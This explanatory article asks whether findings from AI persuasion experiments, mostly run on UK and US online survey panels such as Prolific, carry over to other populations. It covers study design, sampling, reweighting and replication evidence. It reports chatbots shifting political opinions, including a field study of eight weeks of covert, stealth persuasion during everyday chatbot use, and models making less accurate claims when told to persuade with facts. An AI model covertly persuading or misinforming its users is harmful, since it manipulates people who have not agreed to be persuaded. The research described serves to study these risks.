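# Do AI persuasion findings hold outside English-speaking online survey panels?

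## AI persuasion experiments and the people who take part in them

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Today it mostly involves chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Researchers study it mainly through experiments in which some people talk with a chatbot that argues for a position and others do not. The researchers then compare the two groups' opinions. In the largest of these experiments, a conversation of about ten to fifteen minutes has moved political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale.

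Most of the people in these experiments live in the United States or the United Kingdom, answer in English, and have signed up to take surveys for money. Asking whether the results hold for anyone else means asking whether chatbots persuade people elsewhere at all, how strongly they do so, and whether any difference in strength comes from the people, the subject under discussion or the setting. The answers depend a good deal on how the experiments work and on who takes part.

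### A typical experiment, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a British study and one of the largest. It reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. All three experiments used much the same procedure.

Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were adults in the UK who spoke fluent English. They had to pass a short writing task to continue. They then read in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, and gave their age, sex and other details. The software randomly assigned each participant one political issue. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on the issue, using a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box.

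The software then randomly assigned participants either to talk with a persuasive chatbot or to join a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a 200-word message from a chatbot instead of talking with one. For each conversation, the software also randomly chose the model, whether the model would see personal information about the participant, and one of eight persuasion strategies, such as giving facts, telling stories or appealing to moral values. Random assignment, which makes the study an experiment, means that the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. A difference in their opinions at the end therefore comes from the conversation, within a margin of error that statistics can estimate.

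The conversation lasted two to ten turns. Participants could leave after the second turn and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards they rated the same three statements again, explained any change of mind in their own words, rated the conversation and read a closing note about the study. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment without giving a final answer. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses assuming that none of these people had changed their minds, and the main results held.

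The treatment effect is the difference between the average final opinion in the chatbot group and the average final opinion in the control group. If the first group ends at 60 and the second at 50, the effect is 10 points. In practice researchers usually estimate it with a regression that also takes account of each person's starting opinion:

$$\text{opinion after} = a + \tau \cdot \text{treated} + b \cdot \text{opinion before} + \text{error}$$

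Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, and τ is the treatment effect. Including people's earlier opinions doesn't change what τ means, but it makes the estimate more precise because much of the variation in final answers reflects those opinions. A simple before-and-after comparison would be less trustworthy because people often give a slightly different number the second time for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Comparing the treated group with the control group subtracts that drift.

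A reported effect is an average, so 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that a fifth of the participants moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The meaning of a "point" also varies between studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked people on Prolific about American policy issues on a five-step scale and then counted the share who supported each policy. Their chatbots raised the share supporting cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points (pp), compared with about 14 for a short video with a human advocate. A 10-point shift on a 0–100 scale, by contrast, may turn hardly anyone or a great many people into supporters, depending on where they started.

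Control groups differ too. Chen and colleagues mostly showed theirs a video unrelated to politics, while some other researchers had theirs chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Researchers need to account for these differences in measurement before they can tell whether chatbots persuade people in one country, such as the US or Britain, more than people in another.

### What the UK study found

The UK study found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points across its conditions, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, whose opinions had more room to shift. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model shifted them by almost 3 points more. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

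Their best-known result concerns what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which had caused the most public worry, added less than half a percentage point (pp). Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, after validating its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 pp for each extra claim.

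The number of claims mattered more than their quality. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed the researchers' accuracy threshold, but the instruction to use facts made some of the strongest models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The correlation between information and persuasion across strategies was high, at 0.77, but its margin of error ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the exact strength of the link is unknown. Chen and colleagues later used the same fact-based instruction. Averaged over four models, it made no clear difference, and for GPT-4.1 it cut the effect from 17 to 13 pp. This is evidence that the instruction does not work in every case, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of information itself, because a model told to use facts may not actually deliver more of them.

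If people change their minds because they learn something, the effect in other populations should depend on how much people already know about an issue and how much information the model can provide about it in their language. Both may differ between Jakarta and Leeds. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the role of information makes their findings more likely to apply to other AI models and political issues, which is a narrower claim than that they apply to other people. They also favoured issues relevant beyond Britain, at least within the English-speaking world. For most of the list, they filtered out topics so specific to Britain that they would mean little in, for example, the United States.

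### Where the participants come from

An online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for pay. Four panels appear often in research on AI persuasion, and they do not all work in the same way.

| Platform | How people reach a study | How they earn |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Amazon runs it as a general marketplace for small online jobs. Workers browse a list of tasks, with academic studies among them, and pick what they like. | The researcher sets a price for each task and pays after approving the work. |
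| Prolific | Members fill in a profile, and the site offers each study only to people who fit the researcher's criteria. Places go to whoever takes them first. | The researcher sets a reward for each study, above a minimum hourly rate. |
| CloudResearch Connect | The company CloudResearch, which started out with tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, vets its own pool of members. They choose among the studies open to them. | The researcher sets a reward for each study. |
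| Lucid, now part of Cint | This is an exchange. It buys respondents from many separate panel companies and sends them to surveys that still need people of their age, sex or region. | The researcher pays for each completed survey. Respondents get cash, gift cards or points from the company they joined through. |

Researchers use online panels partly because they are fast. The UK team gathered its data in a little over five months, which would be close to impossible with interviewers or in a university laboratory. Earlier comparisons of the platforms also found that people on Prolific give better-quality answers than those recruited elsewhere, which helps explain why so many AI persuasion studies recruit there.

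The same convenience means that many studies draw on one pool of people. The 76,977 participants in the three UK experiments came from 42,357 Prolific accounts, because people could take part in more than one experiment. Many panel members have also been taking other surveys for a long time.

### Volunteers, quotas and random samples

A panel gives researchers a pool of people to recruit from, but they can choose participants from that pool in different ways. The word "representative" causes a lot of confusion about how they chose.

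The simplest approach is a convenience sample, which takes the first volunteers to sign up. For a quota sample, researchers draw on the same volunteers but stop admitting people from each group once they have enough, so that the final mix matches the census on a few traits, typically age, sex and perhaps ethnicity or region. Companies often sell this as a "representative sample", but it is representative only on the traits in the quotas. In other respects, such as trust in strangers, spare time or how much they like typing out their opinions, the participants still reflect the sort of people who join panels.

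Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers nearly everyone in a population, such as all residential addresses in a country, so that each person has a known chance of selection. Some organizations build online panels this way. In the United States, the polling company Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel from random addresses and supplies internet access to households that lack it. Nobody can volunteer for these samples, but they are still imperfect because many people decline the invitation. Each answer also costs far more than on a volunteer panel, so a study with tens of thousands of chatbot conversations would be very expensive.

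All the experiments described here use random assignment, which shows that the conversation caused the change among the people who took part. Random sampling is a separate procedure that supports generalizing from those people to a population. This is part of external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings.

A skewed sample gives the wrong average effect only when the panel differs from the population on a moderator, a trait that makes the treatment effect larger or smaller. Suppose a chatbot moves keen readers by 12 points and everyone else by 4. A panel in which 80% are keen readers will show an average effect of 10.4 points, but in a country where half the people are keen readers, the true average is 8. If the chatbot moved both groups equally, the share of keen readers in the panel would not affect the result.

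The UK sample was a convenience sample, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it did not represent the British population. When they reweighted their key analyses to match the census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed, which is evidence that those three traits were not distorting the estimates. But weighting can correct only for measured traits, and it cannot add people who are missing from the data altogether, such as those who failed the writing task or who spoke only Polish or Urdu.

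### How narrow the evidence is

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools the results of 7 studies into one estimate of how AI persuasion compares with human persuasion. The researchers searched five databases up to May 2025, found 112 different papers, and kept the 7 that compared the two directly and reported enough statistics. Those studies gave 12 effect sizes from 17,422 participants. The average gap in persuasiveness between AI and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people differ), which is indistinguishable from zero.

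Of the seven studies Hölbling and colleagues analyzed, five recruited participants on Prolific, one on Lucid and one on Mechanical Turk. About 12,000 of the 17,422 participants came from Prolific. Most participants were American, and Hölbling and colleagues warn against applying the results to other populations.

The results of the seven studies varied far more than chance would produce. The researchers looked at whether the AI model, the format of the conversation or the subject matter explained the variation. They could hardly do the same for country or type of sample, because these barely differed between the studies. The pooled data therefore contain almost no information about whether nationality or panel membership matters.

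Seven studies are not the whole field. Requiring a human comparison excluded many experiments that test AI just against no persuasion, and the search covered only papers in English, so it may have missed work from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues (2025) reached beyond the usual countries in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a large project with experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

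Newer and larger studies have mostly kept recruiting from the same online panels. All 19,145 participants in Chen and colleagues' two experiments, run in August and November 2025, came from Prolific. The clearest example is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. It compares AI models with ordinary Prolific users, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by about 14 pp more than a neutral chat did. It beat the debaters by 4.6 pp, even though they had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

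The number of factual claims was again closely related to persuasion, for both humans and AI. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points.

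Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues put much effort into finding unusual persuaders, but the people being persuaded were typical of such studies. They were English-speaking adults on Prolific who were paid about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. The paper describes the lay persuaders and the tournament entrants as "UK-representative", but not the people they were trying to persuade. The AI's lead over humans was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, which makes it less likely that one unusual group produced the result. But everyone in those subgroups had opted in, and the researchers acknowledge that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

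In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan published *The weirdest people in the world?*, a review of experiments that compared people across societies. They used the acronym WEIRD for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which had about 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. This skew matters because people in different societies responded differently on many tasks, from sharing money with a stranger to judging the length of lines in an optical illusion. WEIRD subjects were often at one extreme of the range, and Americans were sometimes unusual even among Westerners.

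Some of the findings they reviewed did hold across very different societies. But they argued that researchers had no good way to tell in advance which findings would hold, and so should not have assumed that any particular one did. This problem is worse for AI persuasion research, because members of online panels are a self-selected minority even within the WEIRD countries.

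## The competing views on whether the findings carry over

Two large studies of AI persuasion appeared on 4 December 2025: the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in *Science*, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*. Outside experts commented on both, and *Nature* published the referees' reports on the election paper, with the authors' replies, in a *Peer Review File*. Hardly anyone in these exchanges doubted that chatbots could change some minds outside a survey panel, but there was disagreement about how large the effect would be. Some researchers think the findings carry over largely unchanged. Others suspect that panels make AI look more or less persuasive than it is, and some doubt that any single correction would fit every country and subject.

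### The case that facts persuade people everywhere

The paper that Lin and colleagues first sent to *Nature* covered only the United States. In one experiment, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. In the other, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. An anonymous reviewer, Referee 1, listed the "U.S.-centric focus" among the paper's weaknesses. Lin and colleagues then ran two more experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They chose these countries because important national elections were coming up and team members had expertise in both countries.

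The chatbots moved opinion in the intended direction in all three countries, although by different amounts. Lin and colleagues wrote that their results "unambiguously demonstrate across three different countries, with different electoral systems" that conversations with AI can change voters' attitudes. The United States elects its president through an electoral college, Canada has a parliamentary system, and Poland elects its president by direct vote.

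Lin and colleagues also offered an explanation for why the effect should carry over to other people. In Canada and Poland, they told some of the chatbots not to use facts and evidence, and those chatbots were much less persuasive. They found that unwelcome facts moved partisans even during an election campaign, although theories of politically motivated reasoning predict that facts should make little difference because people's loyalties blind them to evidence for the other side. If chatbots persuade simply by informing people, there is little reason to think that only paid survey takers would respond.

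Several outside experts found this explanation convincing. Ethan Porter, a political scientist at George Washington University, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that facts "can form the bedrock of successful persuasion" even when they conflict with what people already believe. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argued that chatbots change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. Adina Roskies, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, was also encouraged but told Scientific American that apparent facts sway people whether or not they are accurate. A readiness to respond to claims that look like evidence may therefore be universal.

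Referee 1 also asked whether some groups were more susceptible than others. Lin and colleagues checked this with causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for traits associated with larger or smaller treatment effects. According to the *Peer Review File*, gender, education and race made no detectable difference, while older people changed their views somewhat less. Across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics changed their views less, and people who trusted AI changed theirs more. Politically involved people and those who distrusted AI still changed their views to some extent.

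The findings carry over at full strength only if information affects other people as it affects panel members, and if the traits that alter the effect are about as common on panels as elsewhere. The demographic results support the second condition, but only for the traits that Lin and colleagues measured, and they labelled this analysis exploratory. In the American election experiment, the average effect was only two or three points, so a difference between groups would also have had to be fairly large to show up.

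Vargiu and Nai (2025) concluded in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary *Nature* published alongside the paper, that AI has at least the potential to shape political attitudes "across diverse contexts". They had also refereed the paper, and wrote in their signed reviews that the Canadian and Polish experiments strengthened the case for generalizing. In the commentary they were more cautious about real politics, where people choose whether to talk with a chatbot and hear many competing messages.

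### The case that panels exaggerate the effect

Another of Referee 1's objections was harder to answer with experiments in more countries. The researchers had told participants that they would be talking with an AI. The referee wrote that people who choose to spend several minutes doing that may be more open to new arguments than others, especially if they are already on a survey platform and expect to complete a task. In a real campaign, distraction, cynicism or reluctance might weaken the effect.

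Lin and colleagues agreed that this was important and added a caveat to the paper. They wrote that people who join survey panels and choose studies involving AI "may show larger effects than those who do not opt in". Referee 1 later said that the revisions had dealt with all the concerns, but Lin and colleagues had offered no new data on this point and did not estimate how large the difference might be.

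Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, raised similar doubts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. He called both December studies very robust, but noted that Lin and colleagues' participants had volunteered, and that Hackenburg and colleagues had paid theirs and briefed them beforehand. He also said nobody could directly generalize the British results to another country.

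Trust offers a more specific reason to expect exaggeration. Stafford pointed out that participants come to these conversations with an assumption of trust in the AI, or at least willing to give it the benefit of the doubt, and that its persuasive power would disappear without this. Lin and colleagues' finding that trusting participants moved more fits that idea. But like any moderator, trust biases the results only if panel members differ from other people on it. For a trait that changes the effect by a steady amount, the error is roughly:

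$$\text{panel effect} - \text{population effect} \approx b \times (\text{panel average} - \text{population average})$$

Here *b* is the change in the treatment effect for each extra point on the trait. Participants in the American election experiment rated their trust in AI at 54 out of 100 on average. Suppose the general public would average 44, and every ten points of trust add half a point to the effect. The effect measured in the panel would then be half a point larger than the effect in the general public.

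The averages in Canada and Poland were 42 and 58, so these participants were not AI enthusiasts as a group. Researchers would need to ask a random sample the same question to know whether panel members are unusually trusting. Lin and colleagues also cited two working papers in which people changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether they thought the messages came from a human or an AI. This makes it less likely that unusual trust in AI explains the effect.

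People may also drop out during a study. Referee 3 suggested that those who keep talking to the chatbot may be more amenable to it. In the American election experiment, 2,457 people answered all the opening questions and 2,306 finished. Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the experimental groups, which suggests that the comparison between them was fair. This finding doesn't show that the 151 people who left would have responded like those who stayed, let alone that people who never join panels would.

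Some critics who call the results exaggerated are arguing instead that few people would have such a conversation in the first place. In Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Porter predicted that it would be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues had themselves described people's willingness to sustain long political discussions as a "critical bottleneck".

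Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They argue that few chatbot users raise any particular political topic, and that a chatbot that brings one up unprompted may annoy people and lose users. In their field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion during everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. They measured both effects in the same sample, so the gap is evidence that the setting matters, not that panel members differ from other people.

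The two kinds of exaggeration can differ greatly in size. Suppose a conversation moves panel members by 10 points and other people by 8. The panel estimate of a conversation's effect is then a quarter too high. But if only one person in fifty ever has such a conversation, the average change across the population is 0.16 points.

### The case that panels understate it

Panels could also make AI look less persuasive than it is. Nobody in the debate over the December papers defended every part of this argument, and some parts are only hypotheses.

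Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, supports the idea that familiarity with AI protects people from being persuaded by it. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, she described research suggesting that people who know more about how AI models work are less susceptible to them, possibly because they expect mistakes. If panel members know more about AI than the general public, panels would understate the effect, but the research she described doesn't test this. People who use chatbots often also don't necessarily understand them. In their referees' report, Vargiu and Nai asked whether participants' AI habits might explain some of the results. Lin and colleagues then added a question about those habits in Canada and Poland and concluded that they were not a key moderator.

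Like trust, interest in politics could affect whether the findings carry over. Lin and colleagues found that politically involved people were persuaded less, and Scientific American reported that the least politically informed were the most persuadable. The American participants rated their interest in politics at 61 out of 100 on average. If the wider public is less interested, a panel will understate the persuasive effect. This remains a hypothesis until someone compares the panel with the public.

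Another hypothesis, which none of Lin and colleagues' referees raised, is that experienced survey takers are harder to persuade. Someone who has taken part in many persuasion studies may already have met the arguments, which is a form of pretreatment, or may recognize the set-up and resist. Experience could just as easily make people easier to persuade, if practised participants read more carefully and absorb more of what the chatbot tells them.

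Lin and colleagues suggested, more tentatively, that American voters had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts may have had little effect. Participants also discussed the topic they cared about most, which they may have known most about, and this may have reduced the effect further. This explanation would apply to nearly all American voters, whether or not they take surveys, so it is a reason to expect larger effects in countries where voters know less about the candidates, but not among other Americans.

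Other arguments that the experiments understate AI's persuasive effect concern the setting. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the measured effects are "likely conservative" because real exposure to AI is continuous and cumulative, and people may trust it more when it is part of a search engine or messaging app. Velez and colleagues similarly suggested that survey experiments might underestimate the danger because participants talk with an unfamiliar chatbot, and only once. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher at Northwestern University, told Science News that a chatbot might slip a candidate's name into a reply about dinner. None of these arguments is about who joins panels, so a person could accept them all and still think that panel members are unusually easy to persuade.

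### The case against any single correction

Researchers could apply a fixed correction to panel results, for example by subtracting a fifth from a Prolific result to estimate the effect on voters in Brazil. This works only if the gap between panels and other people stays about the same across countries and subjects.

In their replies in the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues warned of "the perils of making broad generalizations" from American presidential politics. Their chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the American presidential race, but the effects were also larger on the psychedelics ballot measure in Massachusetts, so the subject can matter a great deal even within one country. Referee 3 asked whether two-party and multi-party elections might differ. Lin and colleagues added this to their possible explanations, along with voters' earlier exposure to information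 and a difference in the chatbots' instructions, and left it to future research to test them.

Chen and colleagues met the same problem on a single platform. They wanted to compare chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage with a human-made campaign video, but their participants saw a blank page instead of the video because of a technical fault. So they used a result from an earlier experiment, which had also recruited on Prolific and used a nearly identical survey. In that experiment, the video raised opposition to the increase by 9.7 pp. The two samples differed slightly on ten background measures, as might be expected when recruiting at different times. When Chen and colleagues reweighted the earlier sample to match their own, the estimate fell to 5.9 pp.

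Some of that drop may be noise, since the original figure had a margin of error of about three points. Even so, a sizeable adjustment between two groups of American Prolific users is a reason to doubt that one correction would work across countries. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a design better suited to the problem, with tests on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

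The case against a single correction also has limits. Results may differ between countries because the candidates, the timing or the chatbots' instructions differed, rather than the people. And even if researchers cannot predict the size of the effect from a British or American panel, chatbots might still persuade people nearly everywhere.

### Why researchers can hold several views at once

Lin and colleagues partly agree with both positions. They argue that the direction of the effect holds across countries and that panel members may be easier to persuade than people who don't join panels. They also think American voters may be harder to persuade than others because they already know so much about the candidates, and they warn against generalizing from American presidential elections. These claims are compatible because an American panel could overstate the effect on other Americans and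 still understate the effect on Poles.

Errors can also cancel out. If a panel's greater trust in AI adds half a point to the effect and its greater interest in politics removes half a point, the panel's average effect will match the country's. The average could still be wrong on another subject if trust mattered more there or political interest mattered less.

The views divide on these questions of fact:

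- Does the same conversation move a volunteer panel more, less or about as much as a random sample of the same population?
- Do panel members trust AI more, use it more or follow politics more closely than other people in their country?
- Does using AI heavily make people easier or harder for a chatbot to persuade?
- Does long experience of taking surveys change how people respond to persuasion, or only how they answer the questions?
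- How strongly do chatbots persuade people outside North America and Europe, and in languages other than English?
- When effects differ between countries, how much of the difference comes from the people, how much from the subject and how much from the design of the experiment?
- How often do people have long political conversations with chatbots when nobody is paying them to?

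## When a volunteer panel gives the same answer as a representative sample

Volunteer panels are poor at measuring what a country thinks. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), volunteer samples were about half as accurate as randomly recruited panels. But an experiment compares two groups from the same sample, so a skew that affects both equally cancels out. If support for free trade is 10 points higher among panel members than among the public, the chatbot group and the control group both start 10 points too high, and subtracting one average from the other removes the error.

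People on Mechanical Turk hold more liberal views than other Americans. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018) that this difference matters for an experiment only if they also change their views by a different amount.

### How large the error can be

By the formula given earlier, the population's effect differs from the sample's by the moderator's slope, *b*, times the difference between their averages on that trait. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) calls this "strength × imbalance", where strength is *b* and imbalance is the difference between the averages. If either is zero, the sample's effect matches the population's, even if the sample is unrepresentative in other ways.

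Suppose a chatbot moves heavy AI users by 12 points and everyone else by 8, so the difference, *b*, is 4. Heavy users make up 80% of the panel but only 40% of the public. The average effect in the panel is then 11.2 points. The average effect in the public differs by 4 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −1.6 points, which makes it 9.6.

The panel result of 11.2 could also come from very different combinations of effects. This table keeps the same shares of heavy users and shows which combinations would make the public's effect half as large, or zero.

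| Invented scenario | Effect on heavy users | Effect on others | Panel average | Public average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest difference | 12 | 8 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| Public effect is half the panel effect | 14 | 0 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| Public effect is zero | 16.8 | −11.2 | 11.2 | 0 |

The result would be halved only if the chatbot had no effect on people who aren't heavy users. It would disappear only if those people moved 11.2 points away from the chatbot's position, and reverse only if they moved further than that. With the modest difference in the first row, a country with no heavy users would still show an effect of 8 points. A panel can therefore be wrong about the size of an effect and still be a good guide to its direction.

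Several traits can matter at once, and if their influences add up, so do the errors they cause. It would take three or four traits like the one in the first row, all shifting the panel result in the same direction, to halve it.

The formula also assumes that the response changes by the same amount with each one-point increase in a trait. This always holds for a yes-or-no trait such as heavy use, but may not hold for trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 100. If trust mattered only above 70, for example, two groups with the same average trust could respond quite differently because one had more people above 70.

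### Reweighting and its limits

If researchers know how common a moderator is in the population, they can correct for it by reweighting. In the invented example, they would count each heavy user as half a person (40% divided by 80%) and everyone else as three people each (60% divided by 20%). The weighted average effect is 9.6 points, the correct figure for the public.

This correction makes the estimate less precise. The 20% of the panel who aren't heavy users now carry 60% of the weight, so chance variation in their responses affects the result more. With these weights, 1,000 participants give roughly the same precision as 500 would without weighting.

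*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) describes two other ways to make the adjustment. Researchers can use the experiment to model how people with different traits respond to the treatment, then apply the model to data on the whole population. Or they can combine that model with weights in a "doubly robust" estimate, which needs only the model or the weights to be right. All three methods assume that, among people with the same measured traits, whatever leads some to join the sample is unrelated to how strongly they respond to the treatment.

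That assumption fails when a moderator is not measured. Suppose researchers in the invented example weight by age, sex and education but never ask about AI use. If heavy users are spread evenly across those groups, the weighted result will still be 11.2.

Sometimes the experiment includes the right question but no national survey does. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (2016) covers this situation, using a trial that scored how addicted smokers were to cigarettes and a national drug survey of the target population that had no such score. Researchers can try a range of plausible values for the missing population figure and see how much the estimated effect changes. In the invented example, if between 20% and 60% of the public were heavy AI users, the effect would be between 8.8 and 10.4 points. When the experiment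 lacks the question too, researchers also have to guess how much the effect varies with the trait, which widens the range.

Weighting also can't add people who are missing altogether. Suppose a fifth of the public would never join a panel, whatever it paid. If the other four-fifths would move by 9.6 points and this group wouldn't move at all, the average for the whole public would be 7.7. The panel data can't show whether this group would move by 0 points, 9.6 or 15.

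### People are one of four parts

Adjusting a sample addresses only differences between people. Egami and Hartman divide external validity into four parts and, for each part, state the condition under which a result carries over unchanged. The AI persuasion examples here are not theirs.

| Part | What might differ | When the size of the effect carries over |
|---|---|---|
| People | Panel members trust AI more than the public | The traits that lead people into the sample are unrelated to how they respond, after adjustment |
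| Treatments | A campaign uses a weaker chatbot, or one that hides its purpose | The difference between the two versions doesn't change the average effect |
| Outcomes | Researchers record opinions, but votes matter | The effect on the measured outcome equals the effect on the one of interest |
| Contexts | The experiment took place in another country or year | The place or time matters only through factors that researchers have measured and adjusted for |

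When it's unclear whether a difference is one of people or of context, Egami and Hartman check whether the trait varies within the experiment. The British study included both men and women, so researchers could reweight it to match a population with a different sex ratio. Everyone in it spoke fluent English, so it has no data on how people respond in other languages. Language is therefore a difference of context in that study, and generalizing the results to other languages requires either a new experiment or a theory about why language should or shouldn't matter.

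Treatments and outcomes are also hard to adjust for once an experiment is over, so Egami and Hartman advise researchers to make both as realistic as possible from the start. AI persuasion studies have nearly always measured opinions stated minutes after the conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) instead asked participants after the conversation whether they wanted to sign a petition, and reports sizable effects on such behaviour. The tenfold gap that Velez and colleagues found between open and covert persuasion showed that treatment and context also matter when the people stay the same.

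Egami and Hartman also show that predicting the direction of an effect in a new population requires much less than predicting its size, which depends on the conditions in the table. Researchers can test whether the direction holds by deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes and contexts and counting how often it stays the same. Few do this formally. Only 11% of experimental studies in the *American Political Science Review* between 2015 and 2019 included a formal analysis of external validity in the main text.

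### The record for ordinary survey experiments

Political scientists have run the same survey experiments on volunteers and on probability samples for more than a decade, mostly to find out whether they could trust results from Mechanical Turk. The treatments are usually short texts that frame an issue or give people information about it.

*The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (2015), by Kevin Mullinix and colleagues, compared results from Mechanical Turk with those from national probability samples in 20 experiments. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.75. Coppock reran 12 studies on Mechanical Turk in 2015, using nearly identical materials and paying people a dollar for five to ten minutes. The studies covered subjects including gun control, immigration, the death penalty and free trade. The 40 pairs of original and replicated effects had a correlation of 0.85. Of the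 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original samples, 18 were significant again on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction.

For three of the studies, Coppock also recruited a fresh probability sample at about the same time as the Mechanical Turk sample. Results from the two types of sample correlated at 0.96, although this is based on only ten effects. Some of the disagreement in the main comparison may therefore come from the years between the original study and the replication, not from the type of sample.

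These correlations show that treatments with large effects in one sample tend to have large effects in the other, but not that the effects are the same size. If every effect in a volunteer panel were exactly a quarter larger than in the representative sample, the correlation would still be perfect.

In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) used a measure that can detect this kind of error. They combined the two earlier collections into 27 pairs of studies with 101,745 responses and calculated effects separately for 16 groups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60. For each group, they estimated the slope of the line linking the effects on Mechanical Turk to those in the national samples. A slope of 1 means the effects match.

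The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates. They were below 1 for 15 of the 16 groups, so effects tended to be somewhat smaller in the national samples than on Mechanical Turk. At these slopes, a 10-point effect on Mechanical Turk would be about 7 to 10 points in a national sample. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because the groups overlap and all but one of the margins of error include 1.

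Coppock and colleagues also considered two explanations for why the samples agreed so well. The treatments might have affected nearly everyone alike, or people's responses might have differed a great deal, but in ways unrelated to whether they joined Mechanical Turk. If there were large, stable differences between groups, the groups that moved most in the national sample should also have moved most on Mechanical Turk, but usually they didn't. Within each study, the effects for different groups clustered around the overall average, so the researchers concluded that the treatments affected most people by similar amounts.

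In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in psychology. They repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 findings replicated, but those that failed mostly failed everywhere. The results depended more on which effect they tested than on where or with whom they tested it, and taking part online rather than in a laboratory made little difference.

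### Are probability samples a fair benchmark?

All these comparisons share a weakness, because most people also refuse to join probability samples. Coppock cites response rates of around 9% for US telephone surveys. If eager survey takers respond differently from everyone else, a volunteer panel and a probability sample could agree because both overrepresent eager survey takers.

The AmeriSpeak panel, which NORC at the University of Chicago recruits from random addresses, can be used to check this. About 6% of households join after the first letters and calls. NORC then selects some of the others at random and tries much harder to recruit them, with larger payments and usually an interviewer at the door. About 28% of these households join, and their members are the reluctant recruits. They made up about 38% of participants in 50 social science experiments that ran on the panel between 2017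 and 2020 and have records of how each participant was recruited.

The average effects among eager and reluctant recruits were almost identical, and the slope relating the two groups' effects was 1.05 (standard error 0.07). This is better evidence about people who don't normally take surveys than any comparison with Mechanical Turk. But it excludes people who turned the interviewer away, and even the reluctant recruits had been on the panel for several years on average by 2023.

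### Where the agreement breaks down

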